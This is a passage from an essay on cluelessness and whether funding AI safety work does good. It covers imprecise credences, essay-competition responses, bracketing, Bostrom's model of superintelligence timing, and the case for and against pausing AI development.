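Suppose a donor could defend narrower ranges. She is sure that the work lowers the chance of an AI future by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points, and that all of this probability shifts to a future with benevolent humans. She values the AI future at between 0 and 0.5 and the human one at between 0.8 and 1.5. The expected benefit is then between +0.0015 and +0.03, so the work does good on every function in her set, even though the benefit varies twentyfold.

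But she has assumed there are no side effects. Suppose the work might also move some probability from the benevolent human future to the catch-all category, which she still can't value more precisely than −0.2 to 1.5. At her most pessimistic values, a shift of 0.15 points would cancel the whole benefit. That shift is less than a third of the smallest reduction in AI risk she expects. To know that the work does good, she would have to rule out side effects of that size or learn more about what the catch-all category contains.

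A donor needs fairly tight limits on how large the side effects of safety research could be, though she doesn't need precise numbers for everything. For most kinds of safety research, nobody has established these limits yet.

### Whether unknown effects cancel

One natural response is to ignore effects we know nothing about, because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill as accepting this reasoning about how our actions change who gets born over the next few thousand years. Soares, another critic, says unforeseeable events should make us less certain of a forecast without moving it in either direction.

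MacAskill is probably right about births, which are the standard case of simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni thinks the unknown effects of AI safety work are different because we have some information about them. Each time we discover a new way for a project to backfire, we should also change our view of the undiscovered effects, so they should no longer seem perfectly balanced even if they did before.

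Robi Rahman, a commenter, thought this was good news because if we have evidence about the direction of our errors, we can correct for them and act on the new estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

Rahman's comment shows that the argument depends heavily on the second premise. A donor with definite probabilities who learned of a new risk would lower her estimate by a definite amount and know what to do. Losing the symmetry leads to cluelessness only if there is no right amount by which to lower the estimate, so an argument against symmetry can't replace the argument for imprecise credences.

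### Whether unawareness is just uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill deny that unawareness raises a special problem for expected value. They argue that we lack information both when we are unsure which outcome will happen and when we can't fully describe the outcomes, and that we can still make trade-offs in either case. DiGiovanni replies that someone who is merely uncertain knows what she is trading off. She can say, for example, that one option saves two more lives if a vaccine works and one fewer if it doesn't, whereas someone who can't describe the outcomes has nothing definite to enter into the expected value calculation.

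Both sides seem partly right. Every outcome that people reason about groups together many different possibilities. "It rains tomorrow" covers countless different days, nearly all of them alike for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. But "AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in what matters to the donor. So unawareness is a problem when the differences within an outcome are large enough to change the choice.

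Greenblatt, who disagreed with Barnett about AI successors, makes the related objection that precise expected value could still be the right standard for us to aim at, even though we aren't ideal reasoners. DiGiovanni replies that a standard has to suit our actual situation, in which any particular number would be arbitrary. He also doubts that even an ideal reasoner would always have a precise number.

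Other critics argue that precision gives better results. Lewis thinks that people like us make better decisions by choosing definite numbers and maximizing expected value, and Shulman says that blurring our probabilities makes both predictions and decisions worse. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because to say that one method leads to better decisions on average, we first need to choose which decisions to average over and give them precise weights. *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that forecasters' success with precise probabilities in fields like geopolitics doesn't settle how precise we should be, especially about new kinds of problem.

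This answer works better for the far future than for the next few years. Lewis and Shulman have a good case for using definite numbers when forecasters can check the prediction, such as whether a company will release a model, but nobody can check a prediction about the value of a civilization run by AIs.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that, even if credences are imprecise, they don't think any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine their case. They consider even their pessimistic figure of 0.001 lives per $100 unreasonably low. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates the potential for harm. His negative totals come from side effects about as large as the benefit, but he supports them with made-up figures and stories about what could happen, so neither side has shown which credence functions are reasonable. He accepts that disagreements about the third premise partly come down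 to intuitions that are hard to spell out, such as how much to infer from the backfire risks people have discovered so far.

### Whether a best guess beats chance

Perhaps the donor's judgment about which action is better only needs to be right slightly more than half the time, because following it should then do good on average. Lewis thinks the record of forecasters on hard political questions supports this, because judging which actions tend to be better is a similar task.

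If someone's guess about whether the work does good or harm has a probability r of being right, and the stakes are the same size either way, acting on the guess has an expected value of 2r − 1 times the stakes. With r at 51%, that is 2% of the stakes, which could be an enormous benefit. But if the evidence justifies any r from 45% to 55%, the expected value could be anywhere from a loss of 10% of the stakes to a gain of 10%.

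DiGiovanni thinks we are in the second position. Nobody has ever checked a guess about an action's total consequences. The forecasting record is weak evidence in favour of such guesses, while the biases in what occurs to us and the complexity of any explicit model are reasons to doubt them. He sees no clear way to weigh these against each other. If someone replies that her intuition about how to weigh them is better than chance, the same question arises about that intuition.

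Soares and Bergman point out that we have to choose anyway. DiGiovanni agrees but says that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to prefer one option over another. Someone who has to pick a door with no idea what is behind any of them will pick one, but that doesn't mean she had grounds for her choice.

Refusing to rank options also carries a risk. A donor who can't rank a grant to AI safety against a grant to health might swap the first for the second, and later swap the second for a slightly smaller grant to AI safety. Neither swap seems wrong to her, but she ends up with less than she started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson (2022) uses it to argue that rational people must be able to compare all their options. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes we should choose only by looking at the options still ahead of us, which he finds much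 less plausible than his own first premise. A donor who remembers where she started could refuse the second swap.

### Whether the argument proves too much

We also have only rough models of everyday choices, and we often overlook things when making them. Ngo objects that if this doesn't make us clueless about those choices, it is unclear why it should make us clueless about what is good for the world as a whole.

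DiGiovanni thinks everyday decisions differ from AI safety work only in degree. Two actions become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In everyday life we usually understand what causes what, and we have succeeded at similar tasks before, so someone taking a painkiller for a headache can safely ignore considerations she hasn't thought of. We understand the long-run effects of AI safety work much less well, and people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what would help.

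This is a good defence of taking painkillers for headaches. It doesn't show that taking one makes the world better once all its consequences are counted, and on DiGiovanni's view we probably can't know whether it does. He therefore justifies everyday choices by how well they serve everyday goals such as pain relief.

Some philosophers think that if an argument implies nobody can say whether preventing an atrocity makes the world better, we may be more confident that the argument is wrong than that its premises are right. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, such as doubt about whether the external world exists. It notes that if we had to give up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction, we would have almost none left.

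DiGiovanni answers that we can't directly see that an action has better total consequences. We could know this only by weighing up those consequences, which are far too complex for us to trust a feeling about the result. This answer seems stronger for AI safety than for the atrocity. We have a clear intuition that an AI catastrophe would be terrible for the people it happened to, but hardly anyone has a comparably clear intuition about whether a particular research grant makes such a catastrophe less likely.

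### The competition and its winners

Tremlett and Aldred ran their essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and offered about $7,000 in ordinary prizes besides the much larger prize for an exceptional answer. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They gave first prize to Elliott Thornley and joint second prize to Magnus Vinding and a pseudonymous writer who defended a form of bracketing, which sets aside the effects about which we are clueless. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but said their minds hadn't changed significantly. They didn't award the large prize, which remains open.

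### Thornley on third options

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts imprecise credences but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion still doesn't follow. He considers a claim X about which we are so clueless that our set of credences in X includes values below 1% and above 99%. We can choose an action that saves 100 people if X is true, one that saves 100 people if X is false, or one that saves one person for certain. He then adds a fourth option, which is to flip a fair coin to choose between the first two. The table gives the expected number of lives saved.

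| Option | Probability of X is 0.5% | Probability of X is 50% | Probability of X is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet beats saving one person on every probability function, so under DiGiovanni's first premise, we can't prefer either bet to saving the one. Yet saving one person is never the best option, because whatever the probability of X, at least one of the bets saves 50 or more people in expectation. Thornley thinks it would plainly be wrong to save the one, which counts against the first premise.

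Even if we keep that premise, flipping the coin is better than saving one person on every function, so we are justified in preferring it by DiGiovanni's standard. More generally, it can be proved that under fairly mild conditions, if an action isn't best on any function in the set, some lottery over the other actions is better than it on all of them. So if any available action is of this kind, the claim that we can never justifiably prefer one action to another is false.

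Thornley's real-life example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. He argued that no amount of reflection could show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so it could never be the best option. A commenter pointed out that if a cent makes no difference, $5 might be tied for best with those amounts, whereas the result about lotteries requires it to be worse than some other option. Thornley conceded that comparing an action with slight variations of it doesn't rule it out as a best option. We would have to ask directly whether reflection could ever lead us to rank it first or joint first. He still thinks it couldn't for his donation, but admits that this is much harder to test.

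His positive advice is to choose an action that is the single best on at least one function in the set. The simplest way to find one is to write down the probabilities we would give if forced and maximize expected value. As Thornley says, this takes us almost back to where we began.

Clifton called the argument "really neat" but didn't think it solved the practical problem. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one function and terrible on another, on which the best choice is to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule permits both. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views. He also finds it odd to prefer a coin flip when we know that, however the coin lands, we will no longer prefer the option it selects.

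Combining options may be the most useful idea for a donor. Thornley notes that Michael St. Jules has made a similar point about sets of projects. Suppose a safety grant gains 3 units on one function and loses 1 on another, while a second project does the reverse. Either project alone could do harm, but splitting the money equally gains 1 on both functions. This works only if the donor knows that the projects would go wrong in different circumstances and that the losses are smaller than the gains. If each project instead lost 3 where the other gained 1, splitting the money would lose 1 on both functions.

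### Vinding on degrees of justification

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues against the maximality rule, as do two other essays listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). He objects that it lets any single probability function block a ranking. Suppose we can either do nothing for a group of beings who face a lifetime of torture, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality doesn't rank the two because of that nanosecond, so it permits us to do nothing. If a trivial piece of evidence then removed the nanosecond, the action would become strictly better.

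Vinding thinks one action can instead be better than another to some degree. As a simple illustration, he takes the lowest and highest expected values of an action compared with doing nothing. If one is negative and the other positive, the degree to which the action is better is

D = (highest + lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If they are both positive, D is 1, and if they are both negative, it is −1.

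| Range of expected values | Maximality | D |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +100 | Better than doing nothing | 1 |
| −1 to +100 | No ranking | 0.98 |
| −50 to +50 | No ranking | 0 |
| −100 to +1 | No ranking | −0.98 |

On this view, a bed net that saves 60 years of life is slightly better than nothing, even if its long-run effects could range from a loss of a million years of life to a gain of a million. D is 60 divided by a million, or 0.00006, which is so small that any uncertainty about the limits of the range would outweigh it.

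For comparing two actions, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one range from the midpoint of the other and then adjusts for their widths. Clifton pointed out a serious drawback, which is that adding the same background effects to both actions can reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example himself, with four probability functions:

| | Expected values on the four functions | Midpoint of the range |
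|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Action B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A plus the background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B plus the background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

A ranks above B without the background, but adding the background reverses the ranking, even though the difference between A and B on each function stays the same. Vinding thinks this might be defensible because we care about total outcomes, and he prefers it to what maximality implies about torture. He also stresses that the midpoint rule is only one possible graded approach and may not be the best.

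His rule is open to a version of his own objection about vetoes. It uses only the two ends of the range, so one extreme function can have a huge effect. If the range runs from −1 to one million, D is almost 1. Adding a single function with a value of minus one million lowers D to 0, however many functions lie near the top.

The judges had other doubts about the graded alternative. Mogensen was unsure how to understand it, because whether we should prefer one action to another looks like a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought the limits of our ranges were "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice, so we couldn't even say which action was better to some degree. DiGiovanni agreed that the indeterminacy would return. Vinding replied that it would cover a much narrower band of cases than under maximality, and that the evidence for the most promising strategies is stronger than the evidence against them.

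Whether AI safety work is among those strategies still depends on the numbers. If the totals in DiGiovanni's first case, +0.0058 and −0.0122, were the ends of the range, D would be about −0.36, and Vinding's formula would favour doing nothing. If the totals instead ran from +0.0015 to +0.03, as they do with the narrower ranges and no side effects, D would be 1. A graded rule lets a donor act without unanimity, but she still needs evidence about how much good or harm the work could do.

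## Reasons to act if the long-run sign is undetermined

Suppose the donor can't say whether AI safety work does more good than harm over the whole future. She could still choose where to give based only on the effects she can judge. She is confident that a net protects a child from malaria, and that an AI that killed everyone would kill the people she knows. But she would need a reason to leave out the other effects, which are probably larger and which she also cares about.

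### Bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, offer a theory of this kind. Bracketing means choosing by the effects one can compare and setting aside those about which one is clueless. They divide an act's effects among beneficiaries, who could be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. The donor compares two acts for any group of beneficiaries by the unanimity rule, and she is clueless about a group if the probability functions in her set disagree. There are two versions of the theory:

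- **Bottom-up:** She keeps each beneficiary for whom she can compare A with B, drops everyone else, and ranks the acts by their total effect on those who remain.
- **Top-down:** She looks for the largest groups for which she can compare A with B, meaning groups she can't enlarge without becoming clueless. A ranks above B if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one.

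Their main example is a choice between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Funding nets might or might not make it more likely that the world runs out of resources, which would cost future generations dearly. With the numbers Kollin and colleagues make up, the expected effects are:

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations | Everyone |
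|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +5 | −60 to +15 |
| Fund wishes | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

If the donor counts everyone, she can't rank the two charities. Both versions of bracketing set future generations aside, which leaves 10 against 1, so she funds the nets.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. Suppose a donor must choose between two acts. Act A gives Ann 1 unit for certain and gives 10 to either Bob or Cat, depending on an event whose probability could be anything. Act B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would get nothing under A. B produces 20 units whatever happens and A only 11, but the donor is clueless about which act is better for Bob and which is better for Cat. Bottom-up bracketing therefore counts only Ann and favours A, while top-down bracketing counts all three people and favours B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing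 for that reason.

Both versions can also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because the donor may set aside different beneficiaries in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues think she can accept this. They treat the rankings as advice about what to choose, which need not match what is better, and they describe a way of planning ahead that stops her from making a cycle of trades that leaves her worse off.

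In practice, they expect bracketing to favour near-term causes, since we can often tell what would help people in the next few years but rarely what would help people in the distant future. Bracketing itself counts the effects a donor can judge and leaves out the rest, however near or distant they are.

### AI safety as a near-term cause

Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote a plainer post, *Bracketing cluelessness*. One commenter there pointed out that AI might soon kill the people who receive bed nets. If so, setting aside the far future doesn't obviously favour nets over AI safety.

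Counting only people alive today, if $1 billion lowers the chance of everyone dying soon by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. For a given amount of spending, the result depends on the size of the reduction.

| Reduction in risk for $1 billion (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
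| 0.0031 | 250,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1 | 8 million | $125 |

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bed nets save a life for around $4,000, and Kollin and colleagues also give a figure of a few thousand dollars. On those figures, AI safety work is about three times as cost-effective as nets if it reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points. It is about a third as cost-effective if the reduction is 0.001 points, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. Nobody has measured the reduction, so either could easily be the better option.

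Two adjustments make AI safety look a little worse. First, a young child saved by a net gains perhaps 60 years of life, while the average person alive today has about 40 left. The $1,250 estimate for AI safety therefore works out at $31 per year of life, compared with $67 for nets, so its advantage falls from about threefold to twofold. Second, an AI takeover might not kill people. If only a third of takeovers did, the cost of saving a life through AI safety would rise from $1,250 to $3,750, about the same as for nets, although living people might also lose a great deal in the other takeovers.

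The case also depends on when the danger comes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that, if nobody deliberately slows development much, 2027 will probably see AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on a team of the best humans without AI. Before this update, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

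If a takeover could come that soon, its victims would be almost exactly the people alive now, and the donor could care about it without caring about future generations. But her donation would have less time to take effect. A three-year programme to train new safety researchers would do little to prevent a takeover in 2027. If the danger were 40 years away, perhaps half of the people alive today would have died of other causes by then, and she would have decades to look for better evidence.

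Short timelines don't establish whether a grant helps. In reply to a comment about bed nets, another commenter said that AI safety has to pass two further tests. Some particular project must lower the risk in expectation, and it must do more for the beneficiaries who remain in the comparison than the alternatives would. The commenter doubted that any project passes the first test, because we have little evidence about what makes a project prevent a catastrophe rather than cause one.

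To see what this does to the comparison, suppose the donor has $1 billion and is sure that nets would save 250,000 lives.

| Effect of safety work on the risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | What bracketing favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.005 to 0.01 | 400,000 to 800,000 | Safety work |
| Somewhere between raising it by 0.005 and lowering it by 0.01 | −400,000 to +800,000 | Nets |

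In the second row, she is clueless about whether the work is good or bad for an ordinary person, so bottom-up bracketing drops everyone except the children the nets would save. Top-down bracketing gives the same answer, because she is clueless about any group large enough that the safety work might do more good than the nets.

Bracketing therefore removes many of the donor's doubts about AI safety but leaves the worry that the work could backfire. She no longer needs a view about alien civilizations, the welfare of digital minds or the value of humanity's future, but she does need evidence that a project makes AI less likely to kill people in the next few years. That question is much more manageable, and it may have a reasonably clear answer for some projects, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

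The second test may be harder to pass if animals count. The same commenter expected the best animal welfare work to beat AI safety once the far future drops out. But animal welfare work has a similar problem. In Clifton's example, persuading people to eat less meat spares farmed animals but may leave more habitat for wild animals with bad lives. If a donor is clueless about the combined effect on both groups, top-down bracketing gives no guidance. Another commenter, who counts effects on soil mites and nematodes, couldn't say whether stunning farmed shrimp does more good than harm.

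### What living people lose from delay

People alive today also have a reason to want AI sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligent AI might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. If it did, everybody could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average.

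If the alternative is never to build it, and people would otherwise live for another 40 years, building it now raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends on how much the medicine achieves. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%, and with 45 years it would be 11%.

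Few people want to ban superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few months or years. He suggests moving fairly quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely, since researchers can learn most from the actual system. Waiting longer makes sense if people discount extra years of life heavily. Many do, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

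A simpler rule shows what the dispute turns on. Let m be the share of people who die each year and P the current risk of a launch killing everyone. If a successful launch gives people very long lives, waiting another year saves lives when it lowers P by more than roughly

m × (1 − P).

Bostrom's models overstate the harm of short delays about threefold. They use a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are still far from old age. If the risk (P) is 20%, a year's delay must lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at his rate, but only 0.6 points at the actual rate.

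Delay would still cause many deaths compared with the number safety projects prevent. The 800,000 lives in the earlier example equal less than five days of deaths worldwide. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a project that delayed it by five days would lead to as many deaths as it prevented. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the project could delay it by 47 days before the lives lost equalled the lives saved.

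However, time may be far more valuable than this near the end of development. A month's delay would lose at most about 5 million lives, or 0.06% of the population. In Gan's model of the final stretch, losing a month raises the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, which is 160 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. On those numbers, an extra month of safety work would save around thirty times as many lives as the delay lost. If researchers made almost no use of the extra month, the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

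Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations, along with "arcane" matters such as aliens and digital minds. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's describes this approach as one part of a more complicated moral view, not the stance he would endorse overall. For a donor who has bracketed the future, however, the calculations include nearly everything she would count. If she counts the lives that safety work might save this decade, she also has to count the lives that might be lost because of a delay.

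### Whether the division is arbitrary

DiGiovanni also co-wrote the bracketing paper, but he has doubts about bracketing. One is that the donor can divide an act's effects in many ways, and different divisions favour different acts.

| Effect of a net | Value |
|---|---|
| Saving a child now | +60 |
| Raising the risk of extinction by one route she understands | −1,000 to −500 |
| Everything else | −200 to +1,500 |

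The same facts can lead her to either decision, depending on how she groups the effects. She could treat the last two rows as one long-run effect, worth between −1,200 and +1,000. She is clueless about that effect, so she sets it aside and buys the net. Or she could group the two effects whose direction she knows, which total between −940 and −440. She is clueless about everything else, so she sets the rest aside and doesn't buy the net.

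Kollin and colleagues avoid this by making her choose the units before she looks at the effects, but then someone has to say which units are right. Clifton considers people and regions of space and time, and isn't satisfied with either. People matter morally, but dividing effects by person may provide no guidance. Dividing them by region is more likely to provide guidance, but a region doesn't seem to matter in itself.

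Impartial Partially, the pseudonymous prizewinner in the 2026 essay competition, argued for dividing effects by person. According to the judges' comments, which Aldred and Tremlett published, the essay's central idea is that our reasons to help come from particular individuals. In the example with Ann, Bob and Cat, Ann has a clear complaint if the donor chooses B, while neither Bob nor Cat has a clear complaint about either act. On this view, the donor should choose A, as bottom-up bracketing recommends, even though B produces a larger total whatever happens.

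Mogensen replied that this depends on how we pick people out. Let "Twiggy" name whoever would get 20 units under B. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so somebody does have a clear complaint about A. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he would rather count moments in people's lives than whole people. But he doubted it would help a donor much. Nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how those effects balance, so counting them one person at a time may bring the cluelessness back.

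Another essay, which the judges shortlisted, distinguishes moral claims from other moral reasons. It argues that anyone who exists in an outcome has a claim not to suffer serious harm, whoever they turn out to be and whenever they live, but that nobody has a claim to be created. The good lives in a large future may be valuable, but on this view no amount of that value can outweigh a claim. This rules out wrongfully harming living people for the sake of a bigger or happier future population.

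The boundary would stay in the same place even if we could predict the future perfectly, so nobody can accuse the donor of moving it to suit her ignorance. One drawback, which the essay accepts, is that a gentle extinction to which everyone consented would wrong nobody. Another is that the victims of a cruel AI or a cruel dictator would have claims, so she would still be clueless about which of two such futures was worse. She would have a strong reason to stop AI from killing people, but only through projects that she had grounds to think would lower the risk.

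*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, also from the competition, argues that effects we can't estimate at all are like events we can't influence. They matter but can't guide a choice, so it is rational to go by the effects within the "horizon" of what we can estimate. On this view, the extinction risk in DiGiovanni's objection lies beyond the horizon because we can't give it a meaningful probability. That may be true of nets, but it doesn't resolve the general problem, because a donor could have good evidence about one distant effect and none about how it balances against the rest, as in the table above.

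DiGiovanni also questions how strong such a reason would be. If a net's other effects all cancelled out, saving the child's life would be a compelling reason to buy it. He thinks the reason is weaker if those effects instead include strong considerations on both sides that nobody can weigh. This seems right, but a weaker reason can still decide the matter if there is no comparable reason on the other side.

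### Knowledge, savings and influence

Perhaps the donor should put off the decision and prepare to make a better one. Vinding's competition essay suggests doing more research and building up flexible resources. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* tentatively adds slowing dangerous developments, since that might give us time to learn what to do. These suggestions resemble the argument that survival has option value, but they concern what a donor can do in the next few years.

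Research can help someone who is clueless. For example, a donor might be considering a grant that will either gain or lose 10 units, and her probability of a gain might range from 30% to 70%. The grant's expected value then ranges from −4 to +4, so she can't tell whether to fund it. She could first spend 1 unit on a study and fund the grant only if the study is favourable.

| Chance that the study is right | Expected value if a gain has a 30% chance | Expected value if it has a 70% chance |
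|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +2 |
| 80% | 0 | +4 |
| 90% | +1 | +5 |

If the study is right 90% of the time, she should go ahead whichever probability is correct. If it is right 60% of the time, she is as clueless about this plan as she was about the grant. Studies of whether a safety method reduces serious failures might become reliable enough, but it is hard to imagine a study of the value of a civilization run by AIs becoming that reliable.

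A commenter on Clifton's post worried that a donor who brackets everything she is clueless about may never learn about the most important questions. Another noted that whether bracketing favors research depends on who would benefit from the knowledge. If a research project might harm one group and its findings would help a different group, the donor can count the help and bracket the possible harm. If they are the same people, the knowledge has to be valuable enough to outweigh the worst expected harm, or she will bracket both. Clifton accepts that the theory doesn't yet cover when to gather information that would change what she brackets.

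DiGiovanni argues that saving money can also do harm, though it looks safer because it has few side effects. Other people might follow the example of someone who saves and so miss a good opportunity that won't come again, and even private research can draw her attention to a plan that turns out badly. These effects sound trivial, but he thinks the evidence that saving will improve the far future sounds trivial too. Saving may also fail to help people alive today, because if the dangerous period begins in 2027, money that she saves until 2030 may arrive too late to reduce the danger.

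Attempts to gain influence, such as building a movement or getting allies into government, are even harder to judge. A movement that warns about AI can also attract people who want to build AI. DiGiovanni adds that power has many parts, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments and the ability to bargain, and that more of one could mean less of another. Of these options, research on a question that someone can answer soon seems the best, since a donor can at least check whether she has learned anything from it.

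### Slowing down

Slowing AI development is the most ambitious way to buy time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano has gone further and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

Delaying AI by three months could lead to up to 15 million more deaths, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths once it arrived. That is 0.19% of the world's population, so the delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.2 percentage points to be worth it for people alive now. That threshold is fairly low for anyone who thinks the danger is serious and that researchers would use the time well.

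But a pause might raise the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move underground, to less careful countries, or into military projects that outsiders can't inspect. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous jump when it ends. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Enforcing it could require a powerful system of control, and a temporary measure might become permanent.

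DiGiovanni's objection applies to a pause as much as to safety research. A pause changes who builds advanced AI, which governments gain power and which other dangers the world faces in the meantime, and he sees no principled way to weigh these effects over the whole future. The objection applies even to policies intended to keep options open. For example, a pause that led to permanent surveillance would close off more options than it preserved.

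The objection is weaker for the next few years. Many of the failures on Bostrom's list depend on the details of a policy, such as whether it covers military work, limits the growth of computing power, allows inspections and has an end date. A donor may be able to compare specific proposals even if she can't say much about whether "slowing down" is good in general. She would want to know who could evade each one, what researchers would do with the time, and what would have to happen before development resumed.

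### Reasons that don't depend on the total

Some reasons to act don't require adding up consequences. Most people think it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent, to lie to the public about a danger, or to break a promise to stop when tests show that a system is unsafe. An engineer at an AI company can act on these reasons without knowing the long-run effects. Clifton suggests that bracketing could work for moral views as well as for beneficiaries. Someone who gives some weight to maximizing total welfare and some to ordinary morality could set aside the first when it doesn't determine what to do, and follow the second.

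These reasons apply more strongly to people who build AI than to donors. A company that endangers everyone may be violating a duty, whereas a donor who funds bed nets instead of safety research probably isn't. She may still give to AI safety because she wants to protect her family and everyone else now alive, but she would then have to choose projects that are likely to protect them.
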